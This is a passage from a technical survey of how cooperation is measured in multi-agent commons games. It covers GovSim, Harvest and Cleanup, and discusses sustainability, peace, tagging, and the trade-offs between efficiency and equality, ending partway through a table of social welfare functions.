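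The study also examined why groups fail. Without communication, the models that had done best overused the resource by 22% more. Asked in isolation to choose a harvest, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Adding a purely selfish newcomer to four GPT-4o agents that had already played for three months cut the survival rate to 33.3% and equality from 94.4 to 71.7.

Piatti and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average and efficiency by 24 points. They present this as universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence also gave the models the answer to a calculation that many of them got wrong. The experiment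 doesn't separate the effect of universalization from the effect of supplying the limit.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery with three runs per model and got the same passes and failures. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, lasted all 12 months with an efficiency of 99.5%. GPT-4o also lasted 12 months, but its efficiency was only 59% because it caught far less than the lake could replace. Survival time alone would not distinguish the two models. In mixed groups, one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake survived. With four GPT-4o-mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent, the first month's catch usually destroyed the fishery.

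Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 50 games per scenario. With a standard prompt, the resource lasted 26.5% of the 12 months on average. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do raised this only to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their own prompt, which asks each agent to work out from the shared situation whether the resource must be divided and which part falls to its own label, raised survival to 85.2%.

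In the pasture scenario of the same study, the new prompt kept the pasture going for 72.0% of the game, against 49.7% for a rival prompt, but the groups' total gains were nearly equal, at 254 and 257. Groups with the new prompt took about 29 units in each month they survived, and groups with the rival prompt took about 43. Whether the longer survival is an improvement depends on whether anyone will need the pasture after month 12.

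Borah's simulation has four agents, a pool worth $120 that doubles each round, and 12 rounds. With equal agents, five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, sustained the pool in all five runs. The apparent large improvement on 2024 results may partly reflect a weaker incentive to take more. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves. Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, a net gain of $0.25. In GovSim, an agent that takes an extra ton gains a full ton.

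The same payoff rule makes efficiency misleading here. The group earns most by taking nothing, so GPT-4o's agents, which took less than the sustainable limit, earned more than GPT-5's (1,052 against 925). But their efficiency was lower (0.81 against 1.00) because Borah kept GovSim's formula, which counts only what agents extract.

When one agent became a "king", which moved last and could take everything that remained, GPT-5's pool collapsed in all five runs, after 3.8 rounds on average, while GPT-4o's pool survived in all five. In the surviving runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as expected in a game with a known end.

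Scarcity also affects whether a resource lasts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 in charge of their own electricity supply, with a shared reserve to draw on and no way to communicate. They varied only how fast the reserve refilled. When it could refill at least as fast as the agents' combined demand, all three models preserved it. When demand was 10% above the peak refill rate, the average reserve gap was between 0.13 and 0.36, depending on the model, and at 20% above, it was between 0.39 and 0.58. Between rounds 5 and 7 of the 20% condition, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest.

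The collapse was avoidable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the reserve would have lasted under a planner acting for the whole group, and also under purely self-interested agents who gave reasonable weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.95 per round). The models behaved like self-interested agents who gave the future less weight. Such calculations give a stock measure a benchmark, because they help distinguish a group that mismanaged its resource from one that never had enough.

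*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also finds that a method can look better when resources are abundant. Its agents write laws for a GovSim fishery as short programs, vote on them and live under the ones that pass. When fish were plentiful, the rate at which all five agents survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with this method. The advantage disappeared when harvests alone could not feed all five.

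These studies use "survival" in three senses. Piatti and colleagues' survival rate is the share of runs that last to the end, Yuan and colleagues report the share of the 12 months that the resource lasts, and the study of agent-written laws records whether every agent is still alive. GPT-4o's 53.3% in the first sense corresponds to about 78% in the second, so comparing 53.3% with Yuan and colleagues' 26.5% understates the gap.

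### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did rewards dry up during the episode? | S, with the spread of collection times | A record of rewards |
| Did the resource collapse, and when? | Survival time | A record of the stock and a collapse point |
| How much of the possible harvest did the group get? | Efficiency | A known maximum |
| Did the group take more than regrowth could replace? | Total catch against the sustainable limit | The regrowth rule |
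| How much did the group leave for later? | Average stock or reserve gap | A record of the stock |

Most of GovSim's measures are still used in their own field. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports survival time, survival rate, over-usage, total gain and inequality. But GovSim's measures transfer badly to Harvest, where the resource has no single collapse point. Patches die one at a time, the chance of regrowth depends on how the apples are arranged, and nobody knows the best possible total. A researcher could log the number of apples at every step, but would still have to choose a threshold and a reference level.

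S avoids all of this because it can be computed from the rewards that every experiment already records. It works with any regrowth rule and allows rough comparison with results going back to 2017. S and collective return should be reported together, since this makes the worst failures of S easy to detect. A group that waits until step 900 to eat, or a learner too weak to find the apples, will have a high S but a poor collective return. A group that eats steadily and exhausts the map at step 1,000 is harder to detect because it can score well on both. Only a measure of the stock would show that the group could not have continued.

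## Peace and tagging: conflict, punishment and exclusion

Agents can also keep an orchard alive by driving one another out of it. In the 2017 commons game, a hit from the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues introduced a fourth measure, peace, to record how much time a group loses this way. Peace, written P, is the average number of agents in play at a time step:

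P = E[N × T − (steps spent in time-out, added over all agents)] / T

As before, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps and E is the average over episodes. P equals N if nobody tags anybody, and would be 0 if every agent sat out the whole episode. P cannot reach 0 in the commons game, because a tagged agent has to return before anyone can hit it again. Each agent is therefore in play for at least one step in 26, so P for twelve agents cannot fall much below 0.5.

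### Different patterns of tagging with the same score

In an episode of 1,000 steps with twelve agents, 120 tags of 25 steps each remove 3,000 of the 12,000 agent-steps, so P is (12,000 − 3,000) / 1,000 = 9 however the tags are distributed. If they fall evenly, each agent sits out 250 steps and can still collect a reasonable harvest. If all 120 fall on the same three agents, those three miss practically the whole episode and the other nine miss none of it. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by applying the equality formula to each agent's steps in play instead of its return, which gives 1 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

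P also depends on group size and time-out length. A score of 9 means almost complete peace among ten agents but heavy conflict among sixteen, so P divided by N is easier to compare across studies. With time-outs of 50 steps, as in Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, the same 120 tags would reduce P to 6.

A few months earlier, Leibo and colleagues had measured aggression in Gathering by the beam-use rate, which is the number of beam actions divided by the number of steps on which both agents were in play. If two agents fire 100 times between them in a 1,000-step episode, and one or the other is out for 500 of those steps, the beam-use rate is 0.2. Dividing by the full episode would give 0.1. Excluding the steps when an agent is out makes sense because its rival then has nobody to aim at.

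The beam-use rate includes shots that miss, so an agent with poor aim can look as aggressive as one with good aim. It also includes shots fired at random. An untrained agent that chooses at random among the eight actions of the commons game fires about 125 times in 1,000 steps, so twelve of them fire about 1,500 times before any has learned to attack. Even late in training, 10% of each agent's actions were random, so twelve agents that had learned never to tag would still have fired about 150 shots per episode, and some of these would have hit.

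| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Time lost to tags | Misses, and who lost the time |
| Tag count | Successful tags | Misses, and how long each tag lasts |
| Beam-use rate | Shots fired | Whether the shots hit anyone |
| Tags given and received by each agent | Who attacks whom | Why |

The tag counts per agent are the most informative, and a researcher can calculate P from them if the time-out has a fixed length. However, they don't show why an agent tagged another.

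### Attack, punishment and defence

Suppose agent A tags agent B beside a patch of apples. A may want the apples for itself. The tag may instead work as a punishment, if B has just stripped a neighbouring patch. Or A may have harvested this patch sparingly all episode and may tag anyone who comes near. In each case, B is out for 25 steps and P falls by 0.025.

Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the target did beforehand. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) counts punishments of marked and unmarked agents separately, which is easy because its game marks any agent that eats a forbidden berry. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses games in which an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and estimates how likely agents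 of each colour were to be hit.

The same idea would work in Harvest if a researcher first defined over-harvesting, for example as taking the last apple in a patch. The table shows two invented groups with 100 tags each. A "chance" is any time one agent has another in range.

| | Tags on over-harvesters | Tags on restrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 in 200 chances (40%) | 20 in 1,000 chances (2%) |
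| Group 2 | 17 in 200 chances (8.5%) | 83 in 1,000 chances (8.3%) |

P is the same for both groups, but an agent that strips patches has good reason to stop in the first group and gains nothing by changing its behaviour in the second. A gap between the tagging rates does not prove that agents fire to punish, since an over-harvester may simply be the rival most worth removing. But whatever the motive, the gap gives the target a reason to learn restraint.

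### When the beam only fines

Fines do not lower peace (P), so P is not useful in games where the beam only fines agents. In Köster and colleagues' game, for example, a hit subtracts 20 from the user's reward and 35 from the target's. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also has a fining beam and replaces peace and sustainability with two measures of labour.

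Some games impose both fines and time-outs, but P reflects only the time-outs. In Gallego's Cleanup, 40 hits would lower P only from 10 to 9, but they would also reduce the group's reward by 2,040, about three quarters of what the best set of programs earned in an episode. The prompt that reported P to the language model described it as the "absence of aggressive beaming", but the formula counts agents in play, so a shot that misses doesn't change P.

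In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, the first beam hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the agent for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10. Researchers must decide whether a frozen agent counts as out of play, and the peace metric P could differ a great deal depending on that choice.

### Three phases in the commons game

Perolat and colleagues tracked all four measures while a group of independent learners trained on a large open map. They divided training into three phases, which they called naivety, tragedy and maturity, and explained them using collective return (U), sustainability (S) and peace.

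| Phase | Episodes | U | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | High, close to its eventual maximum | Falls steadily | Rises steadily |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Falls to less than half its starting level | Drops sharply | Still high |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Recovers to slightly above its early level | Recovers to slightly above its early level | Falls steadily |

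P began low because the agents fired at random. They gained nothing from tagging and soon learned not to do it, so the most peaceful stretch of training began while apples were still plentiful and continued into the collapse.

Conflict began when apples were so scarce that an agent could profit by removing a rival and eating what the rival would have taken. The agents then learned to tag when apples were less scarce, and eventually even when they were abundant. Collective return (U) and sustainability (S) rose as peace (P) fell. The paper attributes this to each tag taking a harvester off the map for 25 steps, which lowers the effective population and gives the apples time to regrow.

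Tagging could sustain a shared resource by reducing the number of agents harvesting it. Suppose an orchard can regrow at most 2 apples per step and each agent eats 0.2 per step when left alone. Twelve agents eat 2.4, so the stock shrinks until the orchard dies. If tagging always keeps three agents out, the other nine eat 1.8 and the orchard survives. It doesn't matter which three are out, because all the agents eat at the same rate. If some agents ate less than others, tagging only those agents would still help the orchard, but by less.

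The agents learned to rob each other, which happened to keep the number of harvesters below what the orchard could support. They were not trying to conserve it and, as far as the experiment shows, did not single out the greedy, so the recovery is not evidence of deliberate conservation or punishment.

### Tagging switched off, and one agent with a beam

To check that tagging was responsible, Perolat and colleagues trained another group without the tagging action. Its final sustainability was considerably lower, and its agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. P was still at its maximum throughout because no agent could be tagged out of play, so the depletion did not show up in P.

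The comparison shows that the beam mattered but not exactly how. Removing it takes away both the time-outs, which reduce the number of active agents, and the means of holding a territory. An agent with a patch to itself has a reason to leave some apples unpicked, since it will eat whatever grows back. Training a smaller group without a beam would help to separate the two effects. If nine agents without the beam sustained the apples as well as twelve with it, the fall in the number of active agents would be enough to explain the recovery.

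A further experiment, in which only one of the twelve agents could tag, supports the territorial explanation. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, moved over a smaller area than they did and earned more. The apples inside its territory stayed healthy. The other eleven agents shared the rest of the map and generally exhausted it. Perolat and colleagues compare this with fishing communities that have divided their waters into territories, and with laboratory games in which people did the same.

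The tagging agent protected a resource only for itself, so its success does not show that the group did better. The experiment also gave one agent a power that the others lacked, so it could not show whether agents with equal powers would settle into stable territories.

### Walls and inequality

In the last set of experiments, every agent could tag, and the maps differed in how easily agents could exclude others. These were the four maps on which Perolat and colleagues tested whether early advantages last. One map had a richer region. The other three had the same number of apples in the same places, so differences in equality among them came from how easily an agent could guard a region.

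When agents could exclude others more easily, inequality was greater, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the reward for a long time. Which agent earned the most therefore depended partly on the natural features that made a territory defensible and partly on which agent learned to guard it first.

Peace (P) can be high even when most of the group is shut out of the best land. An agent that guards a single doorway may need few tags, because rivals learn to stay away. P can also be low in a group whose agents tag each other constantly but finish with equal shares.

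### The case for reading low peace as failure

Much of the literature treats tagging as a sign that a group has failed to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues classed frequent use of the beam as defection. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* states that aggression in Gathering "wastes time and reduces total welfare". This view is convincing for Gathering, where agents cannot destroy the supply, so tagging only changes who collects the apples and wastes the steps spent aiming.

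Gallego's experiments show how well a peaceful group can do there. One program that a language model wrote after seeing the social measures divides the map among the ten agents and never fires. Programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with this feedback collected 4.59 apples per step on average, close to the ceiling of about 4.8 (the map has roughly 120 places where an apple can grow back every 25 steps). A program written from the reward alone contained elaborate rules for chasing and shooting rivals, which Gallego blames for wasted actions. But Gemini's reward-only programs averaged 4.58, so either the fighting reduced the harvest very little or most of them did little of it. The ten agents also have an unusual advantage because they all run the same program, so they respect the same boundaries and none has to guard its own.

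Perolat and colleagues mixed Harvest policies that tag with policies that do not and plotted the returns of each type. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the mix, so a self-interested agent would always choose to tag. But average return was highest when seven agents did not tag and the rest did, so individual incentives produced more conflict than was good for the group.

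Other work suggests that agents with suitable motives can protect a resource without much punishment. The agents trained on a blend of altruism and fairness harvested steadily in Harvest, though this was tested with only one random seed. Their designers list the agents' reluctance to punish free riders as a limitation, because punishment helps to sustain cooperation among people. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learned norms by watching experienced agents and converged on shared norms even when none existed at the start. The paper discusses sanctions only as a possible addition, partly because designers can often build machines that are motivated to comply. This approach is less useful when the agents come from different designers, some of whom may prefer agents that take whatever they can.

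### The case for enforcement

The opposing view is that groups often need some way to deter over-use, and that a score which penalises every sanction will favour groups that deplete their commons. The run without tagging is the clearest example. The later studies of norms are better evidence for enforcement in the ordinary sense, because they recorded which agents were hit.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents in two games where a group has to agree on one kind of work and stop free riders. In one, berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field they occupy, so the group gains by planting a single colour. In the other, the river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow best when the agents all clean the same kind. Every agent could see a record of who had hit whom and who had held fire with a target in range. From this record, each agent learned to predict which behaviour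 the group would punish. It received a bonus for firing when it predicted the group would approve, and a penalty for firing otherwise.

These groups earned more than ordinary learners, even with the penalties for being hit included. The number of hits did not change noticeably in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain came from a change in who got hit. A count of hits would have shown no improvement in the berry game and a deterioration in the cleaning game, and P might do the same.

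The method did not guarantee good norms, because enforcement in these groups stabilised whatever the group was already doing. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because agents had happened to plant them early and punished those who did otherwise. The learned rules also had to stop changing partway through training. When the agents kept revising them, the group's return rose quickly and then decayed.

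Köster and colleagues show how enforcement can change over time. In their game, one of 24 kinds of berry is poisonous, and the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, so agents that relied on their own experience never learned to avoid it. In a second version, eating the poisonous berry marked the eater, and any agent that hit a marked one gained a net reward of 15. Justified punishments first rose, as agents learned to aim at offenders, and then fell, as they learned not to offend. A third version also banned a harmless berry. This pointless rule gave the agents more practice at punishing, and they ate fewer poisonous berries throughout training than groups with just the useful rule. They also earned more, but only in the middle of training, because punishment itself lowered their return.

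This result is weaker evidence that enforcement will arise on its own, because agents received a bonus for hitting offenders. In the commons game, an agent that tags an over-harvester gains only the apples the target leaves behind, and shares those with everyone nearby. The 2017 agents had a selfish reason to tag, but that experiment does not show that they had any reason to target over-harvesters in particular.

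The rise and fall of punishment also makes a high P hard to interpret. Agents rarely tag when nobody enforces anything, and may tag just as rarely when enforcement has worked so well that nobody offends. A researcher could distinguish these cases by disabling the beam in a trained group and letting the agents continue to learn. If the agents then began to strip the patches, the threat of being tagged had been restraining them.

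## When efficiency and equality conflict, and when they do not

A group sometimes has to choose between a large total return and an even split. The 2017 commons game and Cleanup both suggest this conflict. In the commons game, the only agent that could tag kept its own patch of apples healthy by shutting out the other eleven. In Cleanup, groups often rely on one or two cleaners who eat almost nothing. But many groups fall short on both measures, and a better arrangement would improve both.

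### The frontier and the price of fairness

An outcome that a group can reach in a game is on the efficiency–equality frontier if no other reachable outcome improves collective return (U) or equality (E) without lowering the other. Efficiency and equality conflict only along this frontier, because a group that is not on it can raise one measure without lowering the other.

An outcome on the frontier between collective return (U) and equality (E) need not be Pareto efficient in economists' usual sense, which requires that no agent could gain without another losing. Suppose two agents can earn either 10 each or 50 and 40, and have no other options. Earning 10 each gives U = 20 and E = 1, while earning 50 and 40 gives U = 90 and E = 0.94. Both outcomes are on the frontier, although both agents would prefer 50 and 40.

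The price of fairness is the share of the total that a group gives up for a fair outcome. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, credit the idea to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis and define it as:

price of fairness = 1 − (total return in the fair outcome) / (largest possible total return)

How much collective return is lost by dividing a resource fairly depends on how fairness is defined. Suppose five agents share a field, and each agent's harvest is proportional to the area it gets, up to a limit of 100 apples. Two skilled agents would each need half the field to reach 100, and the other three would each need all of it. The table shows three ways to divide the field.

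| Rule | Returns | U | E | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 200 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness (largest product of returns) | 40, 40, 20, 20, 20 | 140 | 0.83 | 30% |
| Max-min fairness (highest possible lowest return) | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 125 | 1 | 37.5% |

Cao and colleagues found that, among five agents with the same maximum return, proportional fairness reduces collective return by at most 30%. This limit rises with group size, from 6.7% for two agents to about 47% for ten, so experiments with pairs of agents may understate the conflict between efficiency and equality in larger groups.

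These limits assume that the average of any two possible outcomes is also possible. If the agents are also interchangeable, the group can reach perfect equality without lowering its total return by taking the arrangement with the largest total and having every agent spend the same time in each role. Equality can therefore lower the largest possible total only if the agents differ or if changing roles reduces returns.

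### Fixed roles and rotation in Cleanup

Suppose that two of five agents clean the river for a whole episode and earn nothing, while the other three earn 300 each. U is 900 and E is 0.6. If the agents take turns cleaning and lose nothing when they change roles, each earns 180, so U is still 900 and E is 1. The price of fairness is zero, and the group with fixed roles is not on the frontier.

If changing roles instead reduces output by a tenth, each agent earns 162 and the total is 810. The price of fairness is then 10%, and the group has to choose between a higher total and equal returns. It could also rotate for only half the episode, in which case the original cleaners would earn 81 each and the others 231 each, for a total of 855 and an E of 0.79.

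Agents that take turns cleaning lose time walking between the river and the apples, and they lose more when shifts are shorter. Suppose the episode has five shifts of 200 steps, each agent cleans in two of them, and one cleaner changes at a time. Each of the four changes requires two walks. If a walk takes 25 steps, the group loses 200 of its 5,000 agent-steps, or 4%. With shifts of 50 steps it would lose 19%. Longer shifts waste less time but can make rewards less equal. No apples grow until somebody cleans the river, so the agents that clean first give up little.

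Specialisation increases the collective return lost by making returns equal. Suppose the field yields 900 apples when two skilled agents clean and 600 when any other pair does. To equalise returns, the unskilled agents would have to do the cleaning about 69% of the time. The total would then be about 692 apples, or 138 per agent, and the price of fairness would be 23%. If agents could make transfers, which standard Cleanup does not allow, the skilled pair could clean throughout and every agent could still finish with 180.

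The group could also draw lots for the cleaning jobs at the start of each episode, which would avoid the return lost when agents change roles. Equality would then not reduce collective return if the researcher calculates E from long-run average returns, but E would still be 0.6 in each episode.

### A coding agent with two objectives

Gallego's May 2026 preprint, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, compares groups designed for the largest total return with groups designed to help their worst-off member. As in Gallego's earlier work, a language model writes a program that controls every agent and then revises it, usually two or three times. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, works as a coding agent that redesigns this procedure by editing the instructions, the feedback and the library of helper functions. It keeps a change only if the resulting programs score better in test episodes. The score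 is either U or the return of the worst-off agent, the quantity the maximin criterion uses.

The main experiment had 12 runs. Eight were in Cleanup with ten agents, with two repeats for each pairing of two program-writing models and two objectives. The other four were in Gathering with four agents and used only U as the objective. Gallego also tried a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, once per condition. The table gives U as reward per step and averages the two repeats in the main experiment.

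| Game and program-writing model | Objective | U | E | Worst-off return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total return | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet 4.6 | Total return | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Cleanup, Gemma 4 26B | Total return | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
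| Cleanup, Gemma 4 26B | Worst-off return | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total return | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Gathering, Sonnet 4.6 | Total return | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

With Gemini, the average agent earned 320 per episode under the total-return objective and 316 under the worst-off objective. The poorest agent lost 211 under the total-return objective and earned 290 under the worst-off objective. U fell by about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from chance, since the two total-return runs scored 3.15 and 3.25 and the two worst-off runs 3.13 and 3.19.

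The groups differed in how they divided the cleaning. In this version, each cleaning action reduces an agent's reward by 1. Under the total-return objective, the coding agent steered the programs towards permanent cleaners, who lost that reward throughout. In all four runs with Gemini and Sonnet under the worst-off objective, it added an explicit way to share the cleaning. Three of these runs used rotation, and in the fourth all the agents switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how much waste was in the river. The coding agent's instructions described the worst-off objective and listed role assignment as a known strategy, but did not mention rotation.

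The rotation rule in one Gemini run adds an agent's number, from 0 to 9, to the number of shifts completed so far, and the agent cleans if the last digit of the sum is below a fixed number. With three cleaners, agents 0, 1 and 2 clean first, then agents 9, 0 and 1, so only two agents change roles between shifts. With shifts of 50 steps, the rota completes two cycles per episode and every agent cleans for 300 steps.

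With Sonnet, U fell by an average of 18% under the worst-off objective, but the two runs differed widely. One scored 2.93 and the other 2.21, which are 6% and 29% below the total-return average. Gallego attributes the gap to Sonnet's difficulty in writing complex coordination. That seems right, because Gemini found an equal outcome in the same game with almost no loss of U. The 18% drop therefore reflects how hard the equal outcome was for Sonnet to program, rather than a conflict between efficiency and equality built into Cleanup.

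Gemma's results were the opposite. Its total reward was almost twice as high when the objective was the worst-off agent's return as when it was total return, so its total-return program was clearly far from the frontier. Gallego suggests that weaker models may do better with a fairness objective even when the aim is a large total, because it pushes them towards structured coordination. This is only a hypothesis, since there was one run per objective.

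In Gathering, the programs gave each agent the apples closest to it. This is an efficient way to collect the apples, and it also divided them almost equally, although equality was not the goal. Gallego generalises that fairness needs a designed mechanism when only some agents bear the burden of cooperating, but arises without one when all agents face the same temptation. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one game of each kind. In the 2017 commons game, every agent faced the same temptation, but returns were still unequal on maps where an agent could guard a rich region.

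### An equal group that loses everything

Gallego also tested GEPA, a comparison method that improves only the instructions given to the program-writing model. In one GEPA run, with Sonnet and the worst-off objective, every agent cleaned and none ate. E was 1.00 and U was −2.87, which means the average agent's total reward for the episode was −287.

By the definition of the frontier above, the Gemini group with U = 3.16 and E = 0.98 does not beat the group that only cleaned, because its E is slightly lower. But the poorest agent in the Gemini group earned 290, so every agent in it was better off than the average member of the group that only cleaned. A group with a very low return can therefore be on the frontier when U is plotted against E.

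*The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) introduces a "strong price of fairness", which uses the worst fair outcome instead of the best one. This measure is relevant to someone who is guaranteed a fair outcome but cannot choose which. In Cleanup it is very large if fairness means only that E equals 1. Gemma's first program made all ten agents clean constantly, so each lost 1,000 reward. The preprint gives this group an E of 1 and attributes it in a note to near-zero rewards. That is wrong for Cleanup, where the rewards were equal but far below zero.

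Gallego's experiment had only two runs per condition, and the same model did all the redesigning. Each program had access to the whole map and controlled all the agents, so no agent could skip its cleaning shift. A self-interested agent might well skip it. The results show that an equal and productive outcome exists in this version of Cleanup, but not that independent agents would keep to it.

### Agents that learn separately

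Results are less favourable in experiments where each agent learns for itself. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive learners in Clean Up usually split into eaters and cleaners, while agents using their forecasting version of inequity aversion shared the work. The collective returns of their versions were within a sixth of those of methods that observe other agents' actual rewards, and their version of inequity aversion earned the higher return. But two of the methods that used actual rewards left the poorest agent with almost nothing. In these cases, a group could avoid that outcome by giving up at most about 17% of its total return.

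In the two-agent Cleanup study described earlier, the pairs trained on a blend of altruism and fairness scored higher than the selfish pairs on both efficiency and equality, so the selfish pairs did not face a trade-off between the two.

The layout of the map can make the trade-off harder to avoid. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* argues that the unequal starting places in its version of Cleanup worsen the conflict between fairness and efficiency. Its training method still brought the four agents to fairly similar returns and gave the worst-off agent more than any other method did. High returns and even shares also went together in Guo and colleagues' language-model teams, where Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both.

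### A learned allocator for human players

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied the same question with people. Groups of four played online with a shared pool of up to 200 units. In each round an allocator divided units from the pool among the players, and each player chose how many to keep and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40% before going back into the pool. The pool could last indefinitely if the group kept no more than 29% of what it received, which is about 57 units per round from a full pool. Each player could earn more by keeping more than that.

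Three simple allocators served as baselines. One gave equal shares, one gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and one mixed the two rules. The fourth allocator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the surplus, which is the total that players kept. It trained on simulated players, which were networks that imitated earlier participants. Its objective did not include equality.

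Forty groups played up to 40 rounds with each allocator. The Gini coefficients are for the players' individual surpluses.

| Allocator | Surplus | Gini coefficient | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% |
| Proportional shares | Highest of the three baselines | Just under 0.4 | 0% |
| Learned | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | About 36% |

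Equal shares gave players no reason to return anything, so the pool usually collapsed and left everybody about equally poor. Proportional shares rewarded returning units, but a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. This often left a single player to sustain the pool, and in simulations these players returned more than the pool needed, which reduced the surplus.

The learned allocator produced far more surplus than the proportional one and shared it more evenly. It favoured contributors when the pool was low and gave more equal shares when the pool was nearly full. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Among games that lasted all 40 rounds, the correlation between surplus and inequality was 0.69 under the proportional allocator and −0.5 under the learned one. Efficiency and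 equality rose together under the learned allocator because keeping all four players in the game increased both.

Efficiency and equality conflicted again once the allocators were good. Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that approximates the learned allocator by mixing equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is (pool/200)²², which is 1 for a full pool, about 0.3 at 190 units and about 0.1 at 180. In a second experiment, this rule produced a similar surplus to the learned allocator with less inequality, so the learned allocator was not on the frontier between surplus and equality. They then trained a new allocator on more data and tested it against the simple rule, with 80 groups for each. The new allocator produced a higher surplus but also more inequality.

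*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, describes a simulation of this trade-off. The researchers retrained the new allocator with a penalty for inequality. As they gradually increased the penalty, the Gini coefficient and the surplus both fell.

Players preferred the simple rule and rated it as fairer and easier to understand. The comparison somewhat favoured that rule, because the instructions explained how it worked but gave only the aim of the learned allocator. The participants were all from the UK and the US. The game also differs from Harvest, where no allocator limits what agents take. The experiment is good evidence that a better institution can give people both more surplus and more equality, but weaker evidence about groups that have to govern themselves.

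### What a paper that reports only U can hide

If a paper reports only U, readers cannot see a real sacrifice when some agents earn less so that the group total can be high, and no equally productive arrangement would spare them. This is most likely when agents differ in skill, start in different places or take a long time to change roles. In the example with two skilled cleaners, the group can have 900 apples with two members earning nothing, or 692 shared equally. A reader who sees only the 900 cannot tell that there was a trade-off. A simple check is whether any agent finished with less than it would have earned by doing nothing. In Gallego's Cleanup, an agent that stands still and is never hit earns 0, so the agent that lost 211 fails this check.

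Reporting E alongside U may not reveal a loss to the worst-off agent. When the coding agent redesigned the procedure under the total-return objective, the average U of Gemini's programs rose from 1.93 to 3.20 and their E rose from 0.17 to 0.55, but the worst-off agent's return fell from −159 to −211. The fall may be due to chance, because the worst-off agent's return varied widely among the starting programs. Still, a larger total can raise E even if the worst-off agent loses more.

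When agents are interchangeable and can switch roles with little loss, reporting only U hides an equal outcome with almost the same U. Gemini's result in Cleanup is the clearest example. Its U of 3.20 looks like a success, but it doesn't show that sharing the cleaning would have lowered U by only about 1%. In Gathering, reporting only U would have hidden little, because the most productive programs already gave agents nearly equal returns.

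Researchers can test whether efficiency and equality conflict by running the same method again with an objective that rewards equality, then using the two totals to estimate the price of fairness. If the method fails to find the best equal outcome, the estimate is too high, as it probably was with Sonnet. If it fails to find the largest total, the estimate can even be negative. Gemma's two totals give a price of −97% because its search for the largest total stopped far too early.

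## Combining the measures into one score

Collective return (U) and equality (E) cannot rank two groups on the efficiency–equality frontier, because each group is better on one of them. In the earlier Cleanup example, somebody has to decide whether 900 apples with two members earning nothing are better than 692 shared equally. A social welfare function is a rule for making such decisions that turns the list of agents' returns into one number, which a researcher can use to rank any two outcomes.

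### Four functions and three outcomes

Four social welfare functions cover most of the scores in this literature.

- The total is the sum of the returns. It is collective return under another name.
- Maximin is the lowest return in the group.
- Sen's measure is the mean return multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, or mean × E. The economist Amartya Sen published it in *Real National Income* (1976).
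- The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the returns together. Its Nth root is the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking for a fixed group size.

Suppose four agents can finish with one of three sets of returns: A (100, 100, 100, 20), B (70, 70, 70, 70) or C (190, 80, 50, 40).

| Function | A | B | C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
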